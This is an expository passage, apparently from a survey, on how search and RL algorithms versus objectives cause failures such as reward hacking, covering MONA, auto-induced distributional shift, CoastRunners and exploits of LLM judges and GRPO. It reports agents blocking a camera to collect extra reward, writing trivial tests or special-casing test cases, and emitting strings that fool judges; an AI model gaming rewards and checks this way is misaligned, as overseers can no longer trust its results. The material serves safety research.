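The sum covers every ordered pair of candidates in the group, including each candidate paired with itself. Similarity ranges from 0 to 1, and B sets how much the search discounts the scorer's ratings.

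Suppose the beam has room for two candidates and B is 0.3. Two near-copies score 0.90 and 0.89, and a very different candidate scores 0.80. The near-copies have a similarity of 1, so their similarities sum to 4 and the pair's value is 1.79 − 0.3 × √4 = 1.19. The first near-copy and the different candidate have a similarity of 0, so their similarities sum to 2 and the pair's value is 1.70 − 0.3 × √2 = 1.28. The new rule therefore keeps the second pair, whereas ordinary beam search would keep the two near-copies.

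Joo and Klabjan prove that the penalty equals the largest total error the group could have, as long as similar candidates have similar errors and the errors are not too large overall. The rule therefore picks the group whose true quality is highest in the worst case. In practice they have to guess B from how much the scores vary between the steps of a solution.

They tested the rule with two small language models and one scorer. These are the percentages of problems solved on the 500 maths problems that Snell and colleagues also used:

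| Language model | Budget | Best-of-N | Ordinary beam search | Beam search with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16 | 75.2 | 72.4 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 64 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 16 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 63.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64 | 65.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 |

Ordinary beam search scored below best-of-N in three of the four rows, but with the penalty it scored higher in all four. On easier school maths problems, the penalty changed the result by between −0.2 and +1.8 points. The penalty added about 0.3% to the running time.

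Joo and Klabjan report an average improvement of 17–35% over ordinary beam search, but this figure is relative and depends heavily on two contests with 30 problems each. In one, Qwen's score rose from 8.9% to 16.7%, an 88% improvement but only about two more problems solved.

Another test added random noise to the scores on 100 problems. At one noise level, ordinary beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy, or roughly nine problems, while the new rule lost 1.4%, or roughly one problem. At three times that noise level, beam search lost 16.9% and the new rule lost 5.4%.

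### A guarantee for filtered beams

*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) corrects a different kind of overestimation. Its beam search scores partial answers by their probability under the language model and uses a reward model only to choose among the finished answers. The search cannot access the language model's probabilities directly, so it estimates them by drawing N samples of the next token and counting how often each token appears.

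Rare tokens get very inaccurate estimates this way. A token with a true probability of one in a million will usually not appear in 100 samples. If it does, its estimated probability is 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. There are so many rare tokens that some nearly always appear, and they can displace the correct token from the beam. This resembles the example with one exactly scored candidate and many noisy ones.

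Let C be 1 divided by the probability that the model picks the right token, so C is 100 if that probability is 1%. He and colleagues prove that in some cases ordinary beam search loses the right answer at least half the time if N, the number of samples for each partial answer in the beam, is C²/16 or less. When C is 100, that limit is 625 samples.

They fix this by discarding any token that appears too rarely among the samples, before the beam compares scores. They prove that the number of samples needed then grows almost in proportion to C, whereas for ordinary beam search it grows with C² in the hard cases.

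Taken literally, the formulas imply an improvement only when C exceeds about 7,400. Below that, the guarantee for the filtered beam requires more samples per partial answer than C²/16, a number at which ordinary beam search can still fail. With C = 100 and the most favourable value of the other constants, the guarantee requires more than 25,000 samples, compared with 625 for C²/16. Constants in proofs like this are often much larger than necessary, so the filter may help at much smaller C.

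The hard cases are also unusual, because they need C to be at least 50 and far smaller than the fourth root of the number of possible tokens. That implies a vocabulary of well over 6 million tokens. Real vocabularies are much smaller, although the number of possible reasoning steps is not.

The strongest assumption is that, at every length, the language model makes the right partial answer more probable than any other by a margin of κ per token. When two partial answers of length t differ only in their last token, the whole margin must come from that token, so the right token must be at least e^(κt) times as probable as any alternative. The guarantee therefore covers only problems where the right token is always the most probable one, and greedy search with accurate probabilities would also solve those. He and colleagues show that some such assumption is necessary, because without it a beam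 of width 1 can lose the right answer at least three times in four, however many samples it draws.

The filter's threshold depends on the probability of the right token, which nobody knows in advance, so in practice He and colleagues discard tokens that appear less than 30% as often as the most common one. Their main experiments used a simulated language model, in which the filtered beam had its largest advantage when only 1% of unguided attempts succeeded. On easier problems, ordinary beam search did as well once its budget was large enough.

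## Training that looks further ahead and learns to tamper with its reward

Training algorithms also have horizons, because they may credit an action with only some of the rewards that follow it. A longer horizon stopped chess programs from giving up pieces to postpone a loss, but in training it can do harm. Some exploits earn reward only after several steps of preparation, and an algorithm with a short horizon doesn't credit the early steps with that reward.

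### A camera and two boxes

In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues studied this at Google DeepMind in a 4 by 4 grid world with an agent, two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera points along the bottom row toward the hole. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole.

The agent gets 1 point for each box that goes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The episode ends when the camera detects a box entering the hole, which normally limits the agent to one box. But a box in the bottom row blocks the camera's view, so the agent can push the other box in undetected and then push in the blocking box.

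An ideal reward, which the agent never observes, gives 1 for the first box and −1 for the second.

Farquhar and colleagues computed the agent's behaviour by value iteration, which works backward from the horizon. It starts by giving every situation a value of 0 and then repeats the update

value of a situation ← highest available (reward for an action + value of the next situation)

After M updates, the values account for exactly the next M steps. The method covers every action in every situation, so it misses nothing within those M steps.

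Suppose that from one starting position the intended push takes 8 steps and the camera trick takes 20:

| Behaviour | Steps | Stated reward | Ideal reward | Horizon needed to see the payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes in no box | 50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | – |
| Pushes in one box | 8 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 8 |
| Blocks the camera, pushes in both | 20 | 1.80 | −0.20 | 20 |

With a horizon below 8, every plan loses points, so the agent has no reason to approach a box. With a horizon of 8 to 19, it pushes one box in, and with a horizon of 20 or more, it blocks the camera. Blocking the camera raises the total score whenever it fits into the episode, because the second box adds 1 point and 50 steps subtract only 0.50.

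The experiments used random starting positions, so the boundaries were less sharp, but the order was the same. As the horizon grew, the agent first failed at the task, then did it as intended, and then blocked the camera.

### Short horizons with far-sighted approval

The safe range in the example starts at 8 steps because a shorter horizon doesn't reach any reward. Farquhar and colleagues proposed a way to make even a horizon of 1 useful, called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA). An overseer, who may be a person or another model, rates how useful each action looks for the rest of the task. The training methods then differ in what they maximize at each step:

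- ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected sum of all later rewards
- purely myopic training: reward now
- MONA: reward now + approval now

There are also versions in between. With a horizon of M steps, the agent maximizes

reward 1 + reward 2 + … + reward M + approval of the situation after step M

The approval does the same job as the evaluation function at the end of a chess search.

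In the grid world, Farquhar and colleagues computed the best policy for the ideal reward and used its value function as the approval. In the example above, a step toward the intended push scores −0.01 + 0.93 = 0.92, and a step away scores −0.01 + 0.91 = 0.90. An agent that looks only one step ahead therefore does the task properly. Moving a box in front of the camera delays the intended push, which lowers the approval.

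These two scores differ by only 0.02, so a little noise in the approval can make the wrong step look better. Farquhar and colleagues added random errors of various sizes to the approval to imitate an unreliable overseer. The noisier the approval, the longer the horizon the agent needed to do the task well, presumably because a longer horizon brings the actual reward for a box into the calculation. Even with a lot of noise, there was still a horizon at which the agent performed well without tampering. But very noisy approval was worse at preventing tampering than no approval at all.

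The longest safe horizon also depends on the exploit. In another version of the grid world, with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before it started tampering. Designers can therefore limit the horizon to prevent tampering, but if they haven't found the exploit, they don't know how many steps it takes and have to guess a short horizon.

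A short horizon does not protect against a bad source of approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value of the best policy under the stated reward, MONA finds that policy. In the grid world, that policy blocks the camera. With that approval, its first step would score −0.01 + 1.81 = 1.80, so an agent with a horizon of 1 would choose it. MONA works here because the approval comes from a policy that pushes in only one box.

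Ordinary training maximizes total reward, which the current action can raise by changing any later situation or reward. MONA training does not maximize later rewards, so it gives the agent no incentive to set up an exploit for later. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it receives, for example by making a useless action look promising to a human rater.

### Does it work with neural networks?

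Value iteration is practical only in tiny worlds, so Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks in the grid world with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Averaged over ten runs, ordinary training converged on blocking the camera, while MONA converged on the intended push.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the rates from the released data. Networks trained the ordinary way tampered 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. Networks trained with MONA never tampered and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. This calculation confirms the published difference between the two methods but does not independently repeat the training runs.

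Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA worked only because its agents never discovered that they could block the camera. They started training from a network that always blocked it. Training with MONA removed this behavior in about as many steps as it took to teach the task from scratch, so the change in incentives matters even when the agent already uses the exploit.

### Easy tests for its own code

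In a second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on 649 programming problems. The model first wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to solve it. Each step had its own reward:

- The tests earned a score from a second language model, which checked that each one was valid and correct but ignored how much of the problem they covered.
- The code earned the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character. This reward had ten times the weight of the one for the tests.

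Both methods used these rewards. The only difference was that ordinary training also credited the tests with the reward the code earned afterwards, while MONA trained each step on its own reward alone.

A trivial test can be valid and correct, so the agent isn't penalized for it in the first step, and it helps in the second step because it is easy to pass. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, all its tests used the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its code returned the list unchanged. Leaving out the call to the sorting function saved eight characters, which added 0.016 to the reward. Later in training, the agent usually repeated one test and wrote code that returned a constant.

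The MONA agent sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training led to more of the stated reward, but MONA produced code that did better on high-quality tests neither agent had seen. Both agents had tried easy tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them.

MONA did not reward thorough tests either, because the first step's score did not depend on coverage. The variety in its tests probably came from the original model, and MONA gave the model little incentive to change it. The setup was also somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues told it to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. They think this instruction affected what it tried during training.

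### Learners that change their own future inputs

An engineer can lengthen the horizon by accident. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems whose outputs affect their later inputs. A news recommender, for instance, can raise its accuracy by predicting readers' clicks better or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if it exists but the learner behaves as if it did not. They asked whether changing the algorithm but not the score can reveal a hidden incentive.

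Their main test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past. The reward depends on its current action and its previous one:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating costs ½ now and adds 1 to the next reward. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −½. The designers tell the agent to maximize only its current reward, so it should defect. An agent that mostly cooperates fails the test, because cooperation stands for changing one's own future inputs.

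Ordinary myopic learners almost always passed, but many failed once Krueger and colleagues added meta-learning, in which an outer algorithm adjusts the learning process itself. They used population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. Every T steps, it compares their latest rewards, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and slightly changes their settings. Larger populations and shorter intervals led to more failures.

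The payoffs explain why. Suppose five agents are cooperating and one switches to defecting. It earns ½ once, so the outer algorithm copies it. Two steps later, both defectors are earning −½ while the cooperators still earn 0, so the outer algorithm starts replacing the defectors with cooperators. Selection between learners therefore favours those that cooperated in the past, even though each learner is myopic.

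Krueger and colleagues then replaced population-based training with an outer algorithm that maximized the sum of the last T rewards. It produced cooperation only when T was above 1, as expected if the longer time scale was the cause.

Q-learning can fail for another reason, even without an outer algorithm. It keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. The agent can't observe its previous action, so it can't tell which row of the table applies. If defecting looks better, it defects several times in a row. The first defection earns ½ and the rest earn −½, which can lower the estimate until cooperating looks just as good. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent kept cooperating most of the time, but only with a special starting point that included an invented memory of a bad result from defecting. Without that starting point, the agent always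 learned to defect.

A supervised learning test gave similar results. The learner has to predict two random numbers that each average 0, so the best prediction for both is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes exactly 0 at the next step. Predicting above 0.5 adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the other number's variance from the next error. Plain learners predicted close to 0, while population-based training raised the prediction.

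### Swapping environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a fix called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner cooperates, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours cooperation. With context swapping, most results in both tests returned to near those of the plain learners, and no Q-learning agent still cooperated most of the time. However, with ten learners and an interval of one step, up to 20% of actions were still cooperative.

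Context swapping did not work in a simulated news service, where showing readers an article increased their interest in similar ones and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made the readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. At equal accuracy, it caused more change when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below. Context swapping did not noticeably slow these changes. Krueger and colleagues think it doesn't suit this setting because the copies of the service drift apart, so a learner that fits one copy may not fit the next.

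### Is the objective or the algorithm at fault?

Blocking the camera earns the highest possible stated reward, so the failure is objective-driven. In the example with 8 and 20 steps, the objective accounts for a loss of 0.92 − (−0.20) = 1.12 and the planner for none. Changing the reward for the second box to −1 would remove the exploit at every horizon. The easy tests are objective-driven too, since they earn the stated reward and a better search would only find them sooner.

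With a short horizon and good approval, the planner's share in the example is −1.12. The planner misses the exact optimum, and the designer is better off. Search errors protected translation systems in a similar way, but Farquhar and colleagues shortened the horizon on purpose.

One can still argue that the algorithm is responsible, because the two agents in the test-writing experiment had identical rewards and differed only in training method, yet only one cheated. Krueger and colleagues conclude that designers specify their ends with a score, and that their choice of algorithm helps specify the means. On this view, extending the horizon changes the specification even if the reward stays the same.

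This seems right as advice to engineers, but it doesn't change what is to blame in the grid world. Someone who declares total reward as the target has approved of the second box, and a short horizon only keeps the agent from collecting it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the designers instead declared the current reward as the target. Defecting is the exact optimum for that target, so the Q-learning failures are optimizer-driven. They come from estimates that mix up two situations.

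Population-based training is harder to classify. It ranks learners by their latest reward, and an agent that cooperates with a fixed probability q earns on average

½q − ½

which is highest when q is 1. The outer algorithm therefore has a score of its own, and always cooperating maximizes it. If the designers' target is the one they gave the individual learners, the planner is at fault. If choosing the outer algorithm also meant adopting its score, they set two objectives that conflict. Most engineers who add such a tool to speed up training would probably be surprised to hear that they had set a second objective.

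### What a short horizon costs

A myopic agent usually earns less of the stated reward, because it isn't trained to maximize the total. When the reward is accurate, this means the agent does its task less well. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. MONA would be unlikely to find such a move, since an overseer would not have approved of it. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended more monitoring instead.

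The agent can still do better than its overseer. If the approval equals the value of an expert's policy, and the agent optimizes it perfectly, the agent's policy earns at least as much as the expert's. Looking further ahead does not always help. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, the maximum, and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

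MONA does not prevent exploits that fit into a single step. In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report that their agent sometimes wrote code that checked for each test case and returned the expected answer. The penalty for long code made this a poor strategy, but the horizon had no effect on it. Designers therefore need steps small enough for an overseer to judge. MONA also cannot rule out longer exploits, because each step might happen to look good to the overseer.

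Supplying the approval may be the biggest difficulty. The safest approval is based on whether an action would help the overseer finish the task themselves, but that restricts the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. Approval based on better predictions of what will happen can allow more plans, but it may also reward exploits the overseer doesn't understand. If the overseer plays out the whole episode and uses the final reward as the approval, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning.

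Heath tried to learn the approval from data in the camera world. One simple classifier predicted how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour, another predicted how likely it was to lead to tampering, and the approval was the first prediction minus the second. The best run had no tampering but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that fails this often has little chance to tamper, so the absence of tampering is almost no evidence that learned approval is safe.

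*"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), an essay on why trained agents might secretly work against their developers, rejects MONA mainly on the grounds that it would probably limit capability too much. It also argues that current training of language models already shares some of MONA's limits, which help contain the damage from bad rewards. Developers may give up those limits as they trade safety for capability. The essay does not measure this trade-off, but the agent that cheated in the test-writing experiment also got the higher reward, which would make the trade tempting.

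## Which exploit reinforcement learning finds first

With a longer horizon, training can credit exploits that take many steps to prepare. When several exploits fit within the horizon, other factors determine which one a system learns and whether it learns that exploit before it learns the task.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a reinforcement learning agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players try to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect good racing, but the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent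 scored on average 20% more than human players.

This suggests that the objective caused the circling, because circling scored more than anyone could get by completing the course normally. Better search would therefore not have led the agent to race normally. In a 2020 DeepMind post, Krakovna and colleagues make the stronger claim that awarding points for targets made circling the optimal policy.

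But neither post reports an exact optimum for the game. The best plan might be to circle for most of the race and then finish, just as the agent at the button with p = 2 does best by pressing six times and then walking to the gate. With that plan the boat would still finish late, but some of the designers' loss would be due to the planner. OpenAI also describes only one agent, so the case doesn't show whether a different training algorithm would have found the lagoon sooner, later or never.

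### Training reinforces what it samples

Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses policy-gradient methods. The model samples outputs, a reward function scores them, and the algorithm makes the outputs that scored above average more likely. An output the model never samples gets no direct reinforcement, however well it would have scored.

Suppose an exploit scores 0.8, a real solution scores 1 and everything else scores 0. At the start, the model produces the exploit 5% of the time and the solution 0.1% of the time. It stores a preference for each kind of output and turns the preferences into probabilities. Exact policy-gradient training changes each preference at a rate of

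probability × (reward − average reward)

| Stage of training | Average reward | Push on the exploit | Push on the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: exploit 5%, solution 0.1% | 0.041 | +0.0380 | +0.0010 |
| Exploit 95%, solution 0.1% | 0.761 | +0.0371 | +0.0002 |
| Exploit 99.9%, solution 0.1% | 0.800 | −0.0002 | +0.0002 |

At first, the preference for the exploit rises about 40 times as fast as the preference for the solution, although the solution scores higher. The solution starts to catch up only after the exploit has displaced nearly everything else. If a constant push of 1 raises a preference by 1 per unit of time, the exploit needs about 31 units to grow from 5% to 95%. The solution would then need about 2,500 units to grow from 0.1% to 50%, even if the exploit were its only remaining competitor.

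The solution is the exact optimum here, but real training may not reach it because it learns from samples. With 256 outputs per training step, a solution with a probability of 0.1% appears in only about 23% of steps. If its probability were one in a million, a run of 300 steps would have about a 93% chance of never sampling it. A run that ends at the exploit instead is therefore an optimizer-driven failure.

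Many rewards are simply pass or fail, so an exploit and a correct answer can both score 1. The objective is then indifferent between them, and the learner breaks the tie. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, give a formula for a model that learns each prompt separately. If two outputs with probabilities P₁ and P₂ both pass, the logarithm of P₁/P₂ changes at a rate proportional to

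(P₁ − P₂) × (1 − pass rate)

The more common output therefore becomes even more common, until almost everything the model writes passes. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this pattern "rich-get-richer" and uses it to illustrate how much can depend on the model's state before training.

When outputs depend on the same weights, an exploit that is already common does not always become more common. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out when exploits make up a growing share of the outputs that a fixed, imperfect checker accepts. Two influences affect that share. The first always favours exploits, and it gets stronger as their share grows because they then contribute more to each update. The second depends on whether the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones also favour exploits over correct answers.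 If those changes favour correct answers strongly enough, the exploits' share shrinks.

Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor can detect exploits from only the prompts, the outputs, the checker's verdicts and quantities calculated from them, because all of these would look the same if every accepted answer were correct.

### Loopholes that take more work

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) tested how the difficulty of an exploit affects training. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on maths problems and put the correct answer in each prompt. In the easiest version, the prompt gave the answer directly. In the others, the model had to do one, two or three steps of arithmetic to get it, so 12 might appear as 3 × 3 + 3. The reward checked only the final answer, although the designers wanted the model to solve the problem.

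With the direct hint, the model earned nearly the full reward within a few training steps. Each extra step of arithmetic delayed this, but in all four versions the model eventually used the loophole and ended with a reward close to 1.

Wang and colleagues say this supports their hypothesis that a model exploits a loophole when that is easier than doing the task. But even three steps of simple arithmetic are probably easier than most of the problems, so the experiment did not test what happens when the loophole is harder than the task. It also varied the prompts but not the training algorithm, so it isolates the effect of the loophole's difficulty, not the effect of the algorithm.

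The model learned to exploit the direct hint fastest, and this loophole was also among the hardest to notice. A larger model that read its reasoning often missed it. The larger model could usually catch the exploit when the hint required arithmetic, because the smaller model had to write out the calculation.

### Predicting the first exploit

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict before training a model which loophole it would exploit. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on maths problems and used other language models as judges to compare its answers with reference answers. Such judges sometimes accept worthless text, such as a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" or an unsupported claim that the answer is correct. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 such patterns.

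Their predictor, which they call exposure, is the number of rewarded outputs that a pattern should produce in each training step:

exposure = outputs per step × how often the model produces the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

With 256 outputs per step, a pattern that the model produces 4% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of 6.1. A pattern that the model produces 1% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3. Reinforcement learning should find the first pattern sooner, even though the judge accepts the second at a higher rate.

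The original model produced the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 outputs, and three control runs without added patterns showed no exploitation in 300 training steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore first trained the model on its own correct answers, with some of those answers replaced by examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the training examples, and they rotated these rates among the patterns across three starting models.

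They then used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that samples a group of answers to the same prompt. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage sets how strongly the algorithm reinforces or discourages the answer.

Of the 36 main runs, 12 led to exploitation. Lyu and colleagues compared exposure with simpler predictors. The last column of the table shows how well each predictor separated exploited patterns from unexploited ones in 24 of the runs, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

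| Predictor | First exploits named correctly, out of 12 | Separation score |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| How often the judge accepts the pattern | 6 | 0.937 |
| How often the model produces the pattern | 2 | 0.847 |
| The judge's overall accuracy | – | 0.379 |

They also ran six tests with only two added patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of the simpler predictors gave different predictions. The prediction from exposure was correct in all six. In four more runs, they blocked one pattern and used exposure to predict what would replace it or whether the winner would stay the same. Three of those four predictions were correct.

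The starting model matters even when the reward is fixed. Lyu and colleagues did three runs with the same judge, changing only the random seed and the rates of the added patterns. The pattern that the judge accepted most often was the first exploit in only one of the three runs.

The judge also affects whether the model learns an exploit. In runs from the same three starting models, the model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy every time, but exploited one with 93.3% accuracy only once. The more accurate judge happened to be much more likely to accept some of the patterns the model produced. All these runs used GRPO, so they separate the effects of the model and the judge but don't test whether a different learning algorithm would lead to another exploit.

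Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin, because each winning pattern in the main runs began to increase sharply after 234 to 804 rewarded outputs. A pattern with twice the exposure reached that point in about half as many training steps.

However, the first exploit to dominate was sometimes replaced later in training. When one pattern fills most of the outputs, the average reward approaches that pattern's acceptance rate, so only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can score above average. In four of the two-pattern runs, the first pattern to dominate had the lower acceptance rate. The other pattern replaced it by the end of training in three of those runs. In the fourth, the other pattern had disappeared from the outputs, and the first pattern stayed dominant.

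Exploitation happened only when the problems were hard for the model. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the outputs on hard problems and almost two-thirds on easy ones. If a judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, GRPO gives each accepted output an advantage of

√(7(1 − q)/(8q))

An accepted exploit's advantage is 1.87 when q is 0.2 and 0.69 when q is 0.65, so it counts about 2.7 times as much on the hard problems. Dividing by the standard deviation explains only a little of this gap, because without it the advantages would be 0.80 and 0.35, still a ratio of about 2.3. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, which may have contributed.

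It is unclear whether the judge or the learner contributes more to the failure. In two of the extra runs, the judges accepted the winning pattern on 61% of problems. They accept most correct answers, so a model that solved every problem would probably score higher, which makes settling on the pattern a search error. But on any problem where the judge accepts the pattern, it scores the same as the right answer, so the objective favors neither.

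The study used one small model, patterns researchers already knew, and rates that Lyu and colleagues had deliberately raised. A larger model may find exploits that nobody has listed, and no one could calculate the exposure of those exploits in advance.

### Keeping the reward and changing the learner

An experiment that isolates the effect of the learning algorithm has to keep the reward, the starting model and the training data the same. Changing only the algorithm sometimes doesn't change where training ends up.

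*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo et al., 2026) gives an example in which an answer gets one point for being correct and another for being short. A terse guess is always short and is correct 10% of the time, so it scores 1.10 on average. A careful answer is correct 91% of the time and short 10% of the time, so it averages 1.01. At the start of training, the model gives careful answers 45% of the time, terse guesses 5% and useless answers the remaining 50%.

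Li, Woo and colleagues calculated the average course of training under exact policy gradient, GRPO, and GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. All three first made careful answers more common and then switched to terse guesses. They also proved that an idealized GRPO, which uses averages in place of samples, reaches the terse guess from any starting point.

The terse guess maximizes the reward, so the objective causes this failure. The careful answer led at first because it was common, but this lead did not last. Someone who stopped the run early could easily conclude that the reward was sound.

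Fixing the objective worked much better than changing the learner. When Li, Woo and colleagues rewarded brevity only in correct answers, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 58.1% of maths problems within four attempts, compared with 22.0% when they added the rewards for correctness and brevity together.

Best-of-N and reinforcement learning differ from each other much more than these three algorithms do. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller proxy models to imitate its ratings. They then used both methods to optimize a language model against the same proxies, and measured the quality of the results with the gold model.

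They measured how far each method had moved from the starting model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two models give every output the same probability and grows as they differ. Let d be its square root. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is about log N − (N − 1)/N, so choosing from 1,000 candidates gives 5.9, and d is about 2.4. The gain in gold score closely followed these curves:

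- best-of-N: d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α reflects how quickly the score rises at first, and β reflects how quickly over-optimization cancels the gain. Gao and colleagues fitted α and β separately for each method. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Both curves then fall while the proxy score keeps rising.

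The learned reward was the declared target, so the eventual decline comes from the objective under either method. The learner affects how much quality the model gains before the decline and how far it moves from the starting model in doing so. However, the same d does not mean the same amount of optimization, because reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model for a similar gain. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, reinforcement learning had the lower gold score at first but later reached a higher peak. So although the experiment isolates the choice of method, it is hard to say in general which method is safer.

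### A ranking that changes with model size

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with two other policy-gradient algorithms, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) and DAPO, on models that take images and text. RLOO compares each output's reward with the average reward of the other outputs for the same prompt and does not divide by the standard deviation. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that, among other changes, sets separate limits on how far one update can raise or lower an output's probability.

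In this test, the reward was 5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else, although the models were supposed to refuse only risky requests. A much larger model then estimated what share of the outputs were reward hacking:

| Algorithm | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% | 48–53% |
| RLOO | 67–68% | 67–68% |
| DAPO | 67.2% | 45.5% |

The ranges for GRPO and RLOO cover all the model sizes tested. GRPO had the lowest rate for the smallest model, but DAPO had the lowest for the largest, so the ranking of these learners depends on the model even when the reward is the same.

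Always giving the refusal phrase is the exact optimum, so the lower rates may partly reflect slower learning. With the smallest model, RLOO reached a high reward fastest and GRPO slowest. GRPO's apparent resistance could be the same kind of protection a narrow beam gave translation systems, and longer training might remove it.

The size of the rewards may also matter. If one output in a group of eight is the refusal phrase, RLOO gives it an advantage of 6, and GRPO gives it about 2.5. Dividing every reward by ten would reduce RLOO's advantage to 0.6 and leave GRPO's unchanged. Many training programs rescale their updates, which would weaken this effect, but RLOO's higher rate could still come partly from larger steps.

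Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO's normalization dilutes extreme rewards, and that larger models can stay more varied under DAPO's limits. These explanations are plausible, but the algorithms differ in several ways, so testing the explanations would require changing one part at a time.

### Wrong answers that grow longer

Changing one part at a time has exposed a bias in GRPO itself. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the original version of the algorithm divides each answer's update by the answer's length. A token's contribution to the update is therefore weighted by

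advantage / number of tokens in the answer

Suppose a model gives two wrong answers to the same problem, one with 100 tokens and one with 1,000, and both have an advantage of −1. Each token gets a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one. Both answers become less likely, but the short one loses probability faster, so the remaining wrong answers tend to be longer. For correct answers, the advantage is positive, so the bias favours short answers.

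Long and short wrong answers receive the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor the longer ones. An exactly optimal policy would avoid wrong answers of any length where possible. The preference for long wrong answers therefore comes from the optimizer, but it isn't specification gaming, because the extra length earns no reward.

Liu, Chen and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". It stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer and achieved similar accuracy with fewer tokens. The reward stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the learning algorithm caused the lengthening. But because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, comparing it with the original can't alone isolate the effect of dividing by length, and the case against that division comes mainly from the formula.

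Models can also learn to write longer answers because longer reasoning helps them solve hard problems, and this can happen in the same run as this bias. The bias affects wrong answers in particular, so the average length of all answers can be misleading.

### One set of weights for every prompt

A search for a good answer can treat each problem separately, but training changes weights that the model uses for every prompt. Li, Pandey and Chen tested how these shared weights affect exploits. They trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems with 100 possible answers, which let them calculate the probability of every answer exactly.

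Li, Pandey and Chen used a checker that accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer for each problem. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer, without changing the checker's error rate. Before training, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong on average. After training, this share fell to 2.5% when every problem had a different wrong answer and rose to 16.0% when they all had the same one.

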